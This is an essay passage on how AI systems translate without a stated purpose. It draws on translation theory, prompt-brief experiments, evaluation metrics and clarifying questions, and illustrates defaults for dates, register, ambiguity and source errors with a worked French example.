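In a study from Barcelona, *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese, using four different prompts. The first asked only for a translation. The second told the model to act as an expert news translator. The third, based partly on Reiss's text types, described the editorial's background. The fourth, based on skopos theory and Nord, gave the role, background, readers and purpose. Lai and Li wrote each prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which produced 48 translations.

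Two experienced translators marked the errors and agreed on a score out of 10 for each translation. BLEU, in the last column, automatically measures overlap with a human translation.

| Prompt | Human score | Major style errors per translation | Mistranslations in all 12 translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.84 | 2.0 | 0 | 48.80 |
| Role | 8.35 | 0.9 | 3 | 48.28 |
| Background | 8.30 | 1.3 | 3 | 48.37 |
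| Full brief | 8.66 | 0.5 | 3 | 46.59 |

Human judges rated the translations produced with the brief highest, but these scored lowest on BLEU. The brief cut the number of awkward phrases from 38 to 19, while unidiomatic phrases stayed at about 40 with every prompt. The language of the prompt made no meaningful difference.

The mistranslations deserve more attention than Lai and Li give them. Only nine of the 346 errors were mistranslations, too few to prove anything, but all nine came from prompts that supplied a role or background. The full brief's stated purpose was to convey the author's opinion and arguments accurately, so the mistranslations are failures by the client's own standard. Asking for accuracy doesn't guarantee it, and a longer prompt may distract a model.

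This small study used four texts and one model. The two translators kept only their joint verdicts, so nobody can calculate how often they disagreed. Earlier results are also hard to interpret. Lai and Li report that Sui He's 2024 study of ChatGPT found plain prompts more effective than briefs, but Merx and colleagues cite it as evidence that explaining the purpose helps.

### How automatic metrics score a translation

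Researchers rarely have the time or money for human judges, so they mostly rely on automatic metrics. The older ones compare the output with an earlier human translation, called a reference. BLEU counts how many short sequences of words (or of characters, for Chinese) the two texts share. ChrF++ is similar but mainly uses sequences of letters. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so a synonym can earn credit.

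In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict the scores that human judges would give a translation. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes how it works. A language model trained on many languages, called the encoder, converts the source text, the translation and the reference into long lists of numbers. The system condenses these into one list per text, and a second network calculates a single score from the three lists. COMETKiwi, a later version, works without the reference.

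None of these metrics takes the brief as an input. In Merx and colleagues' experiment, instructions lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's scores in all five languages on both ChrF++ and XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET. In 21% to 50% of cases involving conversations and social media, Gemini chose the translation made with the instruction while XCOMET scored the other one higher.

The mechanism is clearest in a metric that counts shared words. Suppose the reference for the sarcastic message were the formal *Je suis contente que vous soyez d'accord*. The informal version shares only two of the reference's seven words, *que* and *d'accord*, while the uninstructed translation matches it almost completely. Merx and colleagues say the references in their collection are in fact rather formal. COMET doesn't count shared words, but a formal reference can still lead it to score formal translations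 higher. Merx and colleagues also suspect that informal text was scarce in COMET's training data.

Reference translations can't explain everything, because Kayano and Sugawara used COMETKiwi, which scores translations without them. It gave Google Translate the highest score, 0.830, and the official translations the lowest, 0.783, while ChatGPT with the purpose stated scored 0.821. Kayano and Sugawara suggest that the metric favours literal closeness to the source text. Some companies had added explanations for foreign readers, and these additions probably lowered the scores of their translations.

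Kayano and Sugawara point out that these metrics put a version of equivalence theory into practice. It is narrower than Nida's or Koller's, since neither thought that a translator could find the right tone by staying close to one existing translation. Falling scores are therefore poor evidence against giving a model a brief. XCOMET even gave the smallest Gemma model a higher score for Javanese when the model had the instructions, although nearly half of the model's outputs were in the wrong language or weren't translations.

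The fall still reflects real changes in the translation. Changing *vous* to *tu* moves a translation away from a formal reference, and so does adding *finalement*. Both lower the score, so it doesn't distinguish an appropriate change from an invented one. A judge who has read the brief may make the opposite mistake and accept both. Merx and colleagues found that XCOMET agreed with human ratings much less than Gemini did, but Gemini had an advantage because it had read the same instructions as the human raters.

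### What would settle the dispute

Merx and colleagues credit Carpuat and colleagues with the view that a translation should be faithful to its purpose and not just its source. Carpuat and colleagues are a little more cautious in their survey. They want researchers to assess whether a translation is fit for its intended use, and recommend an "evaluation brief" that tells judges who the translation is for and how people will use it. They also want more tests in which people use the translation for a task, such as finding housing, hiring someone or following a doctor's instructions.

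Observing how people act on a translation would improve on asking them for a score out of 100, because their actions can reveal errors that their opinions don't. One study gave physicians software that estimates the quality of a machine translation. The software generally helped them decide when to rely on a translation, but it missed the errors that could do patients the most harm.

But tests of use alone won't decide between skopos theory and equivalence, because the two agree in most of these experiments. Merx and colleagues' instructions mainly describe the situation the source text came from. "A sarcastic message between friends" describes the original, and Nida would have wanted the translator to know this and bring out the sarcasm. The Japanese statements were written for investors, among others, and the English translations were also meant for investors. Both are cases of functional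 constancy, where skopos theory itself asks for equivalence. Only Lai and Li's brief changes the function noticeably, from arguing with Spanish readers to informing Chinese readers about the argument, and it still asks for accuracy.

Skopos theory and equivalence theory judge a translation differently when the client wants something the source text doesn't support. The West German publisher of Cardenal's book on Cuba, for example, may have wanted a moderate travel report. If a model had translated the book with that instruction, a judge who saw only the instruction and the German would probably have given the result a high score for adaptedness. A judge who saw only the Spanish and the German would have marked it down for the missing dedication. An experiment with such instructions would show whether models follow them, refuse or warn the user, and how much of the original they lose.

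Another useful test would be to ask two groups the same questions, with one group reading the source text and the other the translation. Carpuat and colleagues mention question answering as a way to check whether important information survives, and it could also catch additions. For the sarcastic message, one question might be "Did the friend disagree at first?" Readers of the English would have to say they can't tell, while many readers of the French would say yes. For Sam's reminder, the questions would be which day the form is due and whether Sam seems annoyed. Researchers could compare the answers for translations made with no brief, an accurate brief, and a brief that is wrong about the readers, since real users sometimes get that wrong.

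Such results would show how often a brief fixes the tone and how often it introduces a false detail, but translators would still have to decide how many false details to accept for a better tone. Someone translating a witness statement would accept far fewer than someone translating a chat.

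## Assuming, inferring or asking when no purpose is stated

Those experiments used a brief prepared in advance, but a user who pastes in Sam's message and types "put this into French" gives no brief. The translator can assume the same purpose for every text, infer a purpose from the text and the circumstances, or ask the user.

### One purpose for every text

Equivalence theorists give the first policy its best support, because they measure a target text against the source text, which the translator always has. Gutt's account also supports it, since readers presume that a translation resembles its original whatever they want it for. A fixed assumption is also predictable, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how its models should behave, gives as a reason for having defaults. It says that working out every preference from general principles is impractical and makes a model's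 behaviour harder to predict. A user who knows the default can learn when to override it.

The translator could assume that the purpose is functional constancy, so a reminder stays a reminder and people can still cook from a recipe. Vermeer started from this assumption with his article for astronomers. The translator could instead always produce a documentary translation, which shows the user what somebody wrote in the other language.

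For an election report, the two are almost the same. They differ more for a text that depends on local customs, such as the German obituary. Strict functional constancy would turn it into a British death notice, but a user whose cousin in Hamburg had sent it would want to know what the original said. Functional constancy is therefore tolerable as a default only in a modest form, which keeps the same kind of text and the same information in natural wording.

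The mistakes also affect different people. A reader can notice that a documentary translation is clumsy and ask for a better one, but can't see what the translator smoothed over in a more fluent one. This favours documentary translation for people who want to understand a text they have received. But Sam reads no French, and wouldn't notice that *un doux rappel* is odd before sending it to Alex.

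If one assumption has to serve everybody, the modest form of functional constancy is the better choice. It still gives readers most of what the original says, whereas a sender can hardly use a documentary translation without rewriting it. Functional constancy works less well for people like the French-speaking judge, who would get a fluent reminder with the ambiguous date already resolved.

### Reading and sending

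How often a fixed assumption is wrong depends on why people want translations. Carpuat and colleagues describe an older division of uses into assimilation (getting the gist of a foreign text), dissemination (sharing the translation with others) and communication (live exchanges such as chats). They cite an estimate of more than a billion users in 2021 and say the growing variety of uses makes it hard to turn the research into better designs. One collection of users' stories includes music students who translate old Italian arias, presumably to understand what they sing.

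*Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires* (2018) reports that assimilation, or reading a translation for the gist, is by far the main use of machine translation by word count. It gives the example of a Russian text translated perfectly into English except that every "a" and "the" is missing. This would probably be fine for someone who only wants to know what the text says, but a publisher would have to edit it heavily.

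Counting words gives a lot of weight to people who translate whole web pages in their browser. Sam's message adds 22 words, and a long product page might add a thousand. The claim is also older than ChatGPT. It doesn't establish how many of the people who type a translation request today want to read the result themselves.

The language of the request is a useful clue to its purpose, and it takes no extra effort from the user. Someone who asks in French for a French version of Sam's English message probably reads French better than English and wants to know what Sam wrote, so they need an accurate account of it. Someone who asks in English can presumably read the message already and wants the French for somebody else, so they need a version that works for that reader.

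The same clue suggests who could answer a question. If Sam requested the translation, Sam knows when the form is due and how well the two of them know each other. Alex also knows how well they know each other but may not know the due date. A note that 07/08 could mean two different dates would help either of them, though Alex would have to write back to Sam to find out which one is right.

The source and target languages are a weaker clue to purpose than the language of the request. Merx and colleagues say that users of deployed systems translate out of English more than into it, citing an earlier study of a translation service for Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Many of those users may be reading English material in their own language, so translating out of English doesn't mean that they plan to send the translation to anyone.

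Even the language of the request can mislead. A French employee in London may type to software in English out of habit. A woman who translates an English hospital letter for her father can read it herself, but he needs to know exactly what it says.

The direction of translation also affects how much a translator can infer from the text. Merx and colleagues tested only translation from English, and they acknowledge that languages that mark register more heavily reveal more about the audience. If Alex replies in French with *vous*, the translator knows how Alex is addressing Sam, although English has no pronoun to show it.

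### Letting the model write the brief

Skopos theorists would prefer to infer the purpose of each text separately, as Vermeer did with his implicit skopos. Merx and colleagues tested whether a language model can infer the purpose from the text around a sentence.

The researchers gave the model an English paragraph with one sentence marked and asked it for a short instruction describing the likely setting, audience and tone. The model then translated the sentence using its own instruction instead of the curated one from the main experiment. For comparison, they also gave the model the paragraph without asking for an instruction, and had it translate either only the marked sentence or all the sentences as a numbered list.

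The table shows how much each method raised adaptedness, the score for how well a translation fits the curated instruction, compared with translating the sentence alone. The figures are averages over five languages.

| What the model worked from | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph, translating the marked sentence | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| Paragraph, translating every sentence | +0.3 | +1.5 |
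| Instruction the model drafted from the paragraph | +6.5 | +8.2 |
| Curated instruction | +9.1 | +10.2 |

The self-drafted brief produced 71% of the curated instruction's gain for Gemma 3 and 80% for Gemma 4. Both models had the same paragraph in the first three rows, so the extra step accounts for the difference. Asking for a brief first makes a model identify the readers before it chooses the wording, the order Nord teaches her students.

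The result held in a second collection with longer documents, where Gemma 3 got 74% of the full gain from the self-drafted brief, while the raw document lowered its adaptedness by 10.6 points. The benefit varied by language, ranging with Gemma 4 from 52% of the full gain in Ukrainian to 88% in Indonesian. GPT-5.4 gained about 3 points from the raw paragraph, more than the Gemma models did, so stronger models may have less need to draft a brief first. Merx and colleagues didn't report self-drafted briefs for GPT-5.4.

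A brief can also leave out something important. In the test where the clue to a person's gender was in the previous sentence, Gemma 3 did worse with its own brief (60.7% correct) than with the raw paragraph (67.5%). This is probably because the prompt asked for the setting, audience and tone, and a summary of these needn't mention that the doctor is a woman. The model no longer saw the paragraph when it translated. The experiment didn't test giving it both the paragraph and the brief, which seems the obvious remedy.

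Merx and colleagues explain the success partly by comparing descriptions of the situation with directives about tone, and they say that most of the benefit comes from the description. Their figures support this for only some of the languages. The description alone achieved more of the full gain than the directive did in Indonesian (86% against 82%) and Ukrainian (76% against 61%), but the directive did slightly better in Khmer (51% against 46%) and much better in Javanese.

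In Indonesian, either part alone produced over four-fifths of the gain, so the model could evidently work out the tone from the situation, but in Javanese it often couldn't. A model may therefore infer a purpose correctly and still be unable to work out what wording it calls for. Self-drafted briefs may avoid some of this problem because they specify the tone as well as the setting.

In all these tests, the model had a paragraph to draw on. Sam's whole message is shorter than most paragraphs, and a model could reasonably read "Hi Alex" and the joke about the badge and draft "a friendly reminder to a colleague". It would then write *ton* and sound consistently friendly to a contractor Sam has never met. A fixed assumption at least fails the same way every time, so users can learn to expect it. A wrong inference is harder to spot, particularly for a sender who can't read the translation.

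People can read a drafted brief, unlike an inference hidden inside the model. If a product showed Sam the line "Assuming a friendly reminder to a colleague" above the French, Sam could correct the assumption without knowing what *ton* means.

### When a question is worth asking

Nord, Vermeer and the ISO standards all call for translators to settle the purpose with the client where they can. When nothing in the text or the circumstances reveals which day Sam meant, a translator can find out only by asking, though this takes the user's time and patience.

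Language models can use the answers to clarifying questions. *Clarify When Necessary*, a 2023 study covering translation among other tasks, gave models ambiguous inputs with and without a clarifying question and its answer, and reports that the exchange generally improved their responses. LLaMA-2, an early open model from Meta, still did badly at translation, which the study attributes to too little multilingual training. The question and answer were part of the input, so this result doesn't show that a model would have thought of the question on its own.

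Models often don't ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested them on 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one interpretation, and found that they recognized ambiguity but rarely asked about it, even counting responses that answered the question and also asked for more information. The task was answering questions, so the rate may differ for translation.

People don't often ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which people gave each other instructions for building with blocks. When an instruction was ambiguous, the listener usually acted on a guess, and the misunderstanding sometimes emerged only later in the conversation. A language model given one of the same dialogues immediately asked what "the previous one" meant and offered the two possibilities.

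Guessing is sensible when the other person can see the result and approve it or object. Sam can't read the French text, so the first objection will come from Alex, possibly in August. The habits of people building with blocks are therefore a poor guide for a translator whose client can't read the translation.

A translator also needs to notice that there is something to ask about. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a shift in research towards systems that detect an ambiguity and then try to resolve it with the user. It also notes that linguists distinguish ambiguity from underspecification. Roughly, 07/08 is ambiguous because it has two definite readings, while "your" is underspecified because it leaves open how well Sam knows Alex. A system that looks for ambiguities in the English might catch the date and miss the pronoun, which becomes a problem only in translation into French.

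Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the translator's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost to the user of reading and answering the question. Asking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance Sam meant July, and Alex would lose an eight-hour working day if the translator guessed wrong. The expected loss is over an hour and a half, while Sam could type "July" in perhaps ten seconds. For the choice between *petit rappel* and *pour rappel*, *L* is close to zero, so it isn't worth asking about. The rule assumes that the user knows the answer, which Sam does but Alex may not.

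The user also has to be able to answer the question. Someone who knows no French can't answer "Should I use *tu* or *vous*?" but can easily answer "Do you know Alex well?" A translator can often avoid the wait by sending the French at once with its assumptions listed below, or by sending two versions. This lowers *c* almost to nothing for users who don't care about the choice. It works less well for a hurried user who copies the first version without reading the rest.

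### Products and published rules

The tone buttons in ChatGPT Translate and the alternative translations that Google announced work like optional questions to the user. A button helps people who already know they want a formal version. Alternatives with tips on when to use each are more useful to someone like Sam, who may not realize that French requires a choice.

Software that calls a translation model directly often leaves no room to infer a purpose or ask about one. The Canadian company Cohere gives developers a sample prompt for its model Command A Translate that consists of "Translate everything that follows into" and the name of a language. The sample code limits each chunk of text to 15 words, though developers can change this. If a program sent such chunks separately, the model would have little to infer a purpose from, and it could not usefully ask about one if the program expected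 only a translation back.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* covers unclear requests in general. The model should provide "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating assumptions" and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It should generally assume that users have the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, while "avoiding unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

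For translation, this means inferring first, stating what one has assumed, and asking only when it matters, which is a sound order. The average reasonable person wants an office reminder to read naturally, which rules out the formal translation with notes. But reasonable people differ on whether the day or the month comes first in a date, so a model can't safely guess the meaning of 07/08 by assuming an average reasonable person. A model following the rules should either state its reading or ask.

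OpenAI also tells models to consider the plausible goals of third parties, which would include Alex. This resembles Nord's principle of loyalty, though the *Model Spec* gives the instructions of users and developers far more weight than Nord gives a client's.

The rules are stricter when a model can act for the user. OpenAI counts sending emails among the side effects a model should control, and wants the model to lean towards caution when the user's goals are unclear and a mistake would be hard to undo. A model that only gives Sam the French text can reasonably attach a note about the date. If it were about to send the message from Sam's mailbox, it ought to ask first.

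These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that included new guidance on false premises and on being clear about a model's limits. None of the listed changes specifically concerns unstated preferences, though the list also mentions unspecified small edits.

### What evidence would decide

A fixed assumption would be good enough if nearly all requests with no stated purpose were made for the same purpose. A translation service could find out by asking a random sample of users, after delivery, what their translation was for and who would read it. Counting requests instead of words would give Sam's message the same weight as a web page.

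The same survey could test how well a model infers purpose. Before seeing the users' answers, the model would draft a brief for each request and estimate how likely the brief was to be right. Researchers could then compare the briefs with the answers and check how much the language of the request helped. The estimates matter because a model that asks only when it is unsure won't ask when it is confident but wrong.

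A translation service could test asking by randomly giving some senders a plain translation, others a translation with its assumptions stated, and others a question about the text's purpose before the translation. It should measure how many people give up or ignore the question, and check what the recipients understood. Ratings from senders wouldn't be enough, because most of them can't read the translation they are sending.

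The test would also need many messages with an ambiguous date or an unclear relationship between writer and reader. In an ordinary sample, serious misunderstandings might be too rare to affect the average, and asking a question would then seem like a waste of time.

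## Which unmentioned properties to keep by default

The request "translate this" leaves almost every property of a text unmentioned, and no single default suits them all. Few people would want a translator to change a phone number, for example, but many would accept losing a rhyme.

The table compares what four theorists would do with each property if the text keeps its purpose in translation, as Vermeer assumes when the client says nothing. Gutt's column follows his direct translation. An asterisk marks an answer that a theorist's own rule or example covers. The other answers are inferences from the theorists' principles, and the theorists might have disputed some.

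| Unmentioned property | Nida | Vermeer | Nord | Gutt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, numbers, names | Keep* | Keep | Keep | Keep* |
| Negation, degree of certainty | Keep* | Keep | Keep | Keep* |
| The act (request, threat, joke) | Keep* | Keep* | Keep* | Keep* |
| Register and address | What a native speaker would say* | What suits the new reader | What makes the same contact* | The same relationship, if the wording shows it |
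| Emotional force, offensive wording | Keep, sarcasm included* | Keep the effect | Keep, but protect the author's reputation* | Keep |
| Ambiguity | Resolve it if that sounds natural | Keep it if the reader needs to see it* | Resolve it and say so* | Keep it if the author meant it |
| Layout and length | Change them where naturalness requires | Follow the new readers' habits | Follow the conventions for such texts | Keep whatever carries meaning |
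| Rhyme and wordplay | Keep them if the meaning survives* | Find a similar device* | Find a similar device* | Keep the point they make |
| Culture-bound references, units | Replace, or add a footnote* | Replace if puzzling* | Adapt to the new reader* | Leave for the reader to look up* |
| Errors in the source text | Correct obvious slips | Correct what stops the text working | Correct and tell the client | Correct slips, keep mistaken beliefs |
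| Gender left open | Neutral, if natural | Neutral, if it suits the reader | Neutral, or ask | Neutral |

All four would keep the facts, the negations, the writer's degree of certainty and the act the writer performs, though Vermeer would do so only if the purpose stays the same. Names are a small exception, because cultures treat them differently. Nord points out that Lewis Carroll's Alice keeps her spelling in French and German but becomes *Alicia* in Spanish and *Liisa* in Finnish.

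Translators can agree on which properties to keep but still fail to keep them. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each mistranslated by most of the systems tested, with rules stating what a translation of each must get right. In one, a German speaker says *Na das hast du ja toll hingekriegt*, a sarcastic "great job". One system wrote "Well, you did a great job", which loses the reproach. Another wrote "Well, you really messed that up", which states the reproach outright. The human translator kept it implicit with "Well, you really made a great job of that, didn't you."

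For the remaining properties, the theorists mainly disagree about who should bridge the gap between the text and its new reader. Gutt's direct translation leaves that work to the reader, while Nida and Vermeer give most of it to the translator. Nord lets the brief decide, so her approach depends most on finding out who the reader is. Some answers also depend on whether the author intended the property. Sam intended the joke about the badge, but certainly not for the deadline to fall on two different days.

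### Offensive wording, forms of address and gender

According to the American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* (2020), members should produce the same emotional impact on the audience, and it would be inappropriate to "clean up" objectionable language. Court interpreters have the same duty. The main argument for softening such language is Nord's translation of Fullat, in which she relied on her knowledge of German academics to reduce a mention of vomiting to "hard to bear".

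An AI translator with no brief has no such knowledge, so it should keep the force of an insult. This is an inference from who can correct a mistake. A sender who finds out that the French is rude can ask for a gentler version, but someone who receives a threat with the menace removed doesn't know that anything is missing. Keeping the force may require a different word, since a literal equivalent may be much stronger or weaker.

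Literal forms of address can mislead as well. In another example from Zouhar and colleagues, a Korean apple seller haggling with an elderly customer calls her *halmeoni*, literally "grandmother", which is a polite way to address an elderly woman one doesn't know. Most systems wrote "Grandma", which would make an English reader think the seller was her grandchild. The human translator wrote "Ma'am".

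None of the four theorists seems to have a rule for a person whose gender the source text leaves open. If the context settles the gender, the translator should follow it. Translation systems often don't. For example, systems translated "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech with *sestry*, which implies the nurses are women. If nothing settles the gender, a neutral wording adds nothing false, provided it doesn't draw attention to itself. The American Translators Association warns members against imposing American gender-neutral language, in most cases, on a language that is "by nature patriarchal". By that standard, *malheureusement* is fine for Sam's "I'm afraid", because nobody would notice it. The inclusive spelling *désolé·e* is riskier, since a French reader might take it as a sign of Sam's politics.

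### Ambiguity

*Source text issues*, a guide from the translation agency Gengo, includes the sentence "My mother never made chocolate cake, which we all hated." The family may have hated the cake or the lack of it. A French translator has to choose, because *que nous détestions tous* refers to the cake and *ce que nous détestions tous* to the mother's never making one. Gengo tells translators to choose one of the most likely readings and recommends leaving a comment that asks the customer for clarification or states the interpretation. Nord reached much the same solution for the passage about the darkness in John's gospel.

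Choosing one reading of an ambiguous text is the wrong solution when the author meant both. A famous Latin oracle tells a soldier *ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris*, word for word "you will go you will return never in war you will perish". The soldier comes home if the pause falls before "never" and dies if it falls after. Most of the systems that Zouhar and colleagues tested added commas to their German translations that gave only the reading in which he returns. The human translator left out the punctuation, which makes for odd German but keeps both readings, so the oracle is right whether he lives or dies.

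A translator should keep an ambiguity if the author intended it or if someone, such as a judge, may have to rule on it. If the ambiguity is accidental, the translator had better resolve it when they know which meaning was intended, and disclose it when they don't. Gutt's and Vermeer's principles together support this, though neither writer states it as a rule for requests without a brief.

Machines have difficulty recognizing which case they have. On average, the language models in the benchmark met all the rules for an example only 7.2% of the time. This rose to 12.9% when they first wrote their own rules, and to 89.8% when they were given the human contributors' rules. Some of those rules give away the answer (that *babka* in one text means a pastry, for instance), and the benchmark includes only hard examples. But the gap suggests that models can often keep a property once somebody has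 named it, and are much worse at working out which property matters.

### Errors in the source text

Garrido (2015), in *Deficiencias del texto de partida en la traducción de textos*, argues that translators of textbooks and popular science must correct the original's mistakes in the translation itself. He quotes two German specialists, Fleischmann and Schmitt, who say that a fault in the source text explains a fault in the translation but doesn't justify it. After more than twenty years of technical translation, Schmitt expected faults in every kind of technical text. The faults he lists include wrong figures and units, typing errors that change the meaning, and text that contradicts the picture beside it.

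Garrido also updates outdated texts. An *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on fluorine describes a chlorofluorocarbon as the coolant in most household refrigerators. His Spanish version adds that such compounds damage the ozone layer and that industry has been phasing them out since 1989. The addition helps a student, but a reader who wanted to know what *Britannica* said would think its editors wrote it.

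Garrido makes an exception for deliberate falsehoods. The German medical dictionary *Pschyrembel* has a solemn entry on the stone louse, a fictional stone-eating animal it calls "the smallest native rodent". Garrido rightly says this isn't an error for a translator to fix. But his own Spanish version calls the creature an insect "of gnawing habits", which corrects the joke's deliberate misclassification of a louse as a rodent.

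A machine that corrects too eagerly can make a translation worse. The Czech sentence *Frnk, a byly pryč* means "Whoosh, and they were gone". Google's Gemma 4 apparently took *Frnk* for a misspelt name and produced the Dutch for "Frank, and they were gone."

Professionals handle errors in the source text differently depending on the purpose of the translation. According to *Handling factual errors in the source text*, a page on a translators' wiki, a translator should keep an error in a court exhibit and mark it "[sic]". In publicity material, the translator should correct gross errors, highlight the corrections and report them to the client. The European Commission's *Translation Quality Info Sheets for Contractors* (2017) tell translators of legal acts to report any errors in a separate message.

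When nobody has stated the purpose, the safest policy is to fix slips that carry no information, such as Sam's hypothetical "teh form", and to translate factual claims as they stand, with a warning beside the translation if one seems wrong. A tenant whose landlord has quoted the wrong rent needs to see the wrong figure. The model may also be wrong about what is an error, for example when a text names a minister who took office after the model's training ended. Garrido's students lose little, because the warning also gives them the correct fact. This policy is an inference, and it conflicts with his view that corrections belong in the text.

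### Units, wordplay and layout

*Joint translation and unit conversion for end-to-end localization* (2020) describes localization as making a text look and feel as if somebody had created it for its new audience. Its examples include turning 10 feet into 3 metres and 55 °F into 12.8 °C. Ten feet is 3.05 metres, so the conversion loses 5 centimetres. That hardly matters in a novel, but it does if the reader is buying a shelf. The temperature has the opposite problem, because "12.8" looks more precisely measured than "55".

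Checking software can encourage bad conversions. The evaluation prompt in *MAATS* (2025), which borrows MQM's categories, tells a language model to count "5ft" as an error where readers expect "1.52m", and "$100" as an error where they expect "100€". A translator who followed the currency example literally would change the price.

In a passage reprinted by Bible Research, Nida lists the *homer* and the *ephah*, two biblical measures of volume, among the terms whose foreign associations a translator can rarely avoid. For everyday units, a translator can keep the author's figure and add a converted one, as in "10 ft (3.05 m)". This would be clumsy in fiction, where the translator can simply choose one. Number formats, however, must change, because a German who reads an English "1,000" in a German text will take it for the number one.

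Rhyme and wordplay are among the easiest properties to give up when translating a practical text and among the hardest when translating a poem. For Olivier's remark on *tomber enceinte* (literally "to fall pregnant"), Nord suggests using the German *niederkommen*, an old-fashioned word for giving birth that literally means "to come down", and rewriting the passage to be about something that knocks the woman to the ground. This keeps the joke, but German readers would think that Olivier, a Frenchwoman, was commenting on a German verb. Someone who only wanted to know what Olivier wrote would be better off with the French phrase and a literal translation.

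Whether to keep the source's layout depends on the kind of text. The European Commission requires the sentences of legal acts to begin and end where they do in the source text. For press releases and web pages, it invites translators to split long sentences and paragraphs, rearrange information and write catchier headlines. An AI translator could usually tell a regulation from a press release without a brief. When the kind of text is less obvious, keeping the paragraphs as they are helps users find the same place in both texts. Some limits can't be inferred from the source text, though. In one of Zouhar and colleagues' examples, the German translation of an error message had to be under 20 characters, and the translator learned this only from the instructions.

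### Changes the user cannot detect

A simple rule for all these cases would be to require a note only when the translation departs from the source. One argument for this is that a user who reads only one of the two languages can't compare the texts and will assume that they match. An unannounced departure therefore leaves the user with a false belief about the source text, while a close rendering doesn't.

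There is good evidence that users miss changes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. Two of the translations were faulty. One turned *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs of many languages") into "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right picture showed a floor with writing on it, and the wrong one showed a wall of sticky notes.

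Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not errors in meaning. Those with none didn't rate any of the faulty translations as significantly worse, even the clumsy ones, which native English speakers had recognized in earlier checks. When an error pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish made worse choices. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people rely on bad translations more because they don't know how else to decide than because they are confident.

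The study is limited evidence for a rule about notes. Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, the stakes were low, and the faults were plain errors rather than choices a translator might defend. All the visitors could also read the language of the translation, whereas Sam can't read the French at all and so is worse off than any of them.

Another result seems to contradict it. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) classed 325 of the 333 errors that evaluators reported (98%) as detectable from the target text alone. But that is the share a careful evaluator could find, while the museum visitors are evidence of what people actually find. The count also excludes changes that nobody reported, and someone reading only the French couldn't detect a smooth addition like *finalement* in the sarcastic message.

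Even bilingual readers may need to know what to look for when judging a translation. Zouhar and colleagues had 22 bilingual annotators score a sample of translations twice. At first they gave human translations 81.4 points out of 100 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.0. After they had seen the rules for each example, the human score rose to 90.8 and Gemini's fell to 68.1. The annotators may partly have deferred to the rules, but many had probably overlooked the problem at first.

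The argument fails because its other step, that a close rendering creates no false beliefs, is wrong. The copied 07/08, "Grandma" and "1,000" all mislead, and the reader can no more detect this than if the translator had invented something. But changing "5 pm" to *17 h* doesn't change what the reader believes and needs no note.

A better rule is to add a note when the reader is likely to draw a false conclusion that matters, whether the translator has changed the wording or copied it. This rule is an inference, extending Nord's observation that translators can deceive people by translating "faithfully". Notes can also be overused. Reinke explained in a footnote that *Marie-France* is a French women's magazine, which Nord thought German readers could work out from the name and the context.

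Close rendering still has one advantage, which is that a translator who departs from it usually knows and can say so. But a translator may copy a trap without noticing it, so an AI translator told only to announce its departures would not mention Sam's date. It has to check separately for the usual traps, especially dates, number formats, forms of address and gender.

### If Alex asks for the French

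Suppose that Alex, who reads French but little English, has received Sam's message and pastes it into an AI translator. (The language of the request would usually show which of the two is asking.) Alex wants to know what Sam wrote and what to do about it:

> Bonjour Alex, petit rappel pour le formulaire : il est à rendre le 07/08 à 17 h au plus tard. Pas de formulaire, pas de badge, malheureusement ! Sam

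In English, roughly: "Hello Alex, little reminder about the form: it is to be handed in on 07/08 at 5 pm at the latest. No form, no badge, unfortunately!" Underneath, and clearly apart from Sam's words, goes a note:

> Note : 07/08 peut vouloir dire le 7 août ou, si Sam écrit les dates à l'américaine, le 8 juillet.

("07/08 may mean 7 August or, if Sam writes dates in the American way, 8 July.")

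Copying the figures is right here because the note prevents a misreading and Alex can find the same figures in the English. A translation with only *7 août* would hide that somebody had interpreted the date.

*Le formulaire*, "the form", avoids the choice between *ton* and *votre*, and it sounds less like a public notice than *formulaire à rendre*. It drops "your", but Alex will almost certainly know whose form Sam means. *Bonjour* is slightly more formal than "Hi", but it avoids guessing how familiar Sam and Alex are. The translation keeps the clipped phrase because Sam wrote it that way and French allows it.

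### If Sam asks for the French

Now Sam, who reads no French, pastes in the same message in order to send the result to Alex. This time the text itself has to be right, since Alex may never see a note. One question in English settles the date: "Does 07/08 mean 8 July or 7 August?" If Sam answers July, the French can be:

> Bonjour Alex, petit rappel pour le formulaire : il est à rendre le 8 juillet à 17 h au plus tard. Sans formulaire, pas de badge, malheureusement ! Sam

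If the software can't ask, it can give two versions with English labels, one for July and one for August. Sam then has to choose before copying, which is safer than a guess with a footnote.

Only the date and the start of the last sentence differ from Alex's version. *Sans formulaire* ("without a form") is a little less curt than the matching halves, and Sam presumably cares more about not offending Alex than about keeping a four-word pattern. The French still avoids *tu* and *vous*, so the translator doesn't need to ask which to use and can add a note in English saying, "This works whether or not you know Alex well. If you're friends, I can make it warmer."

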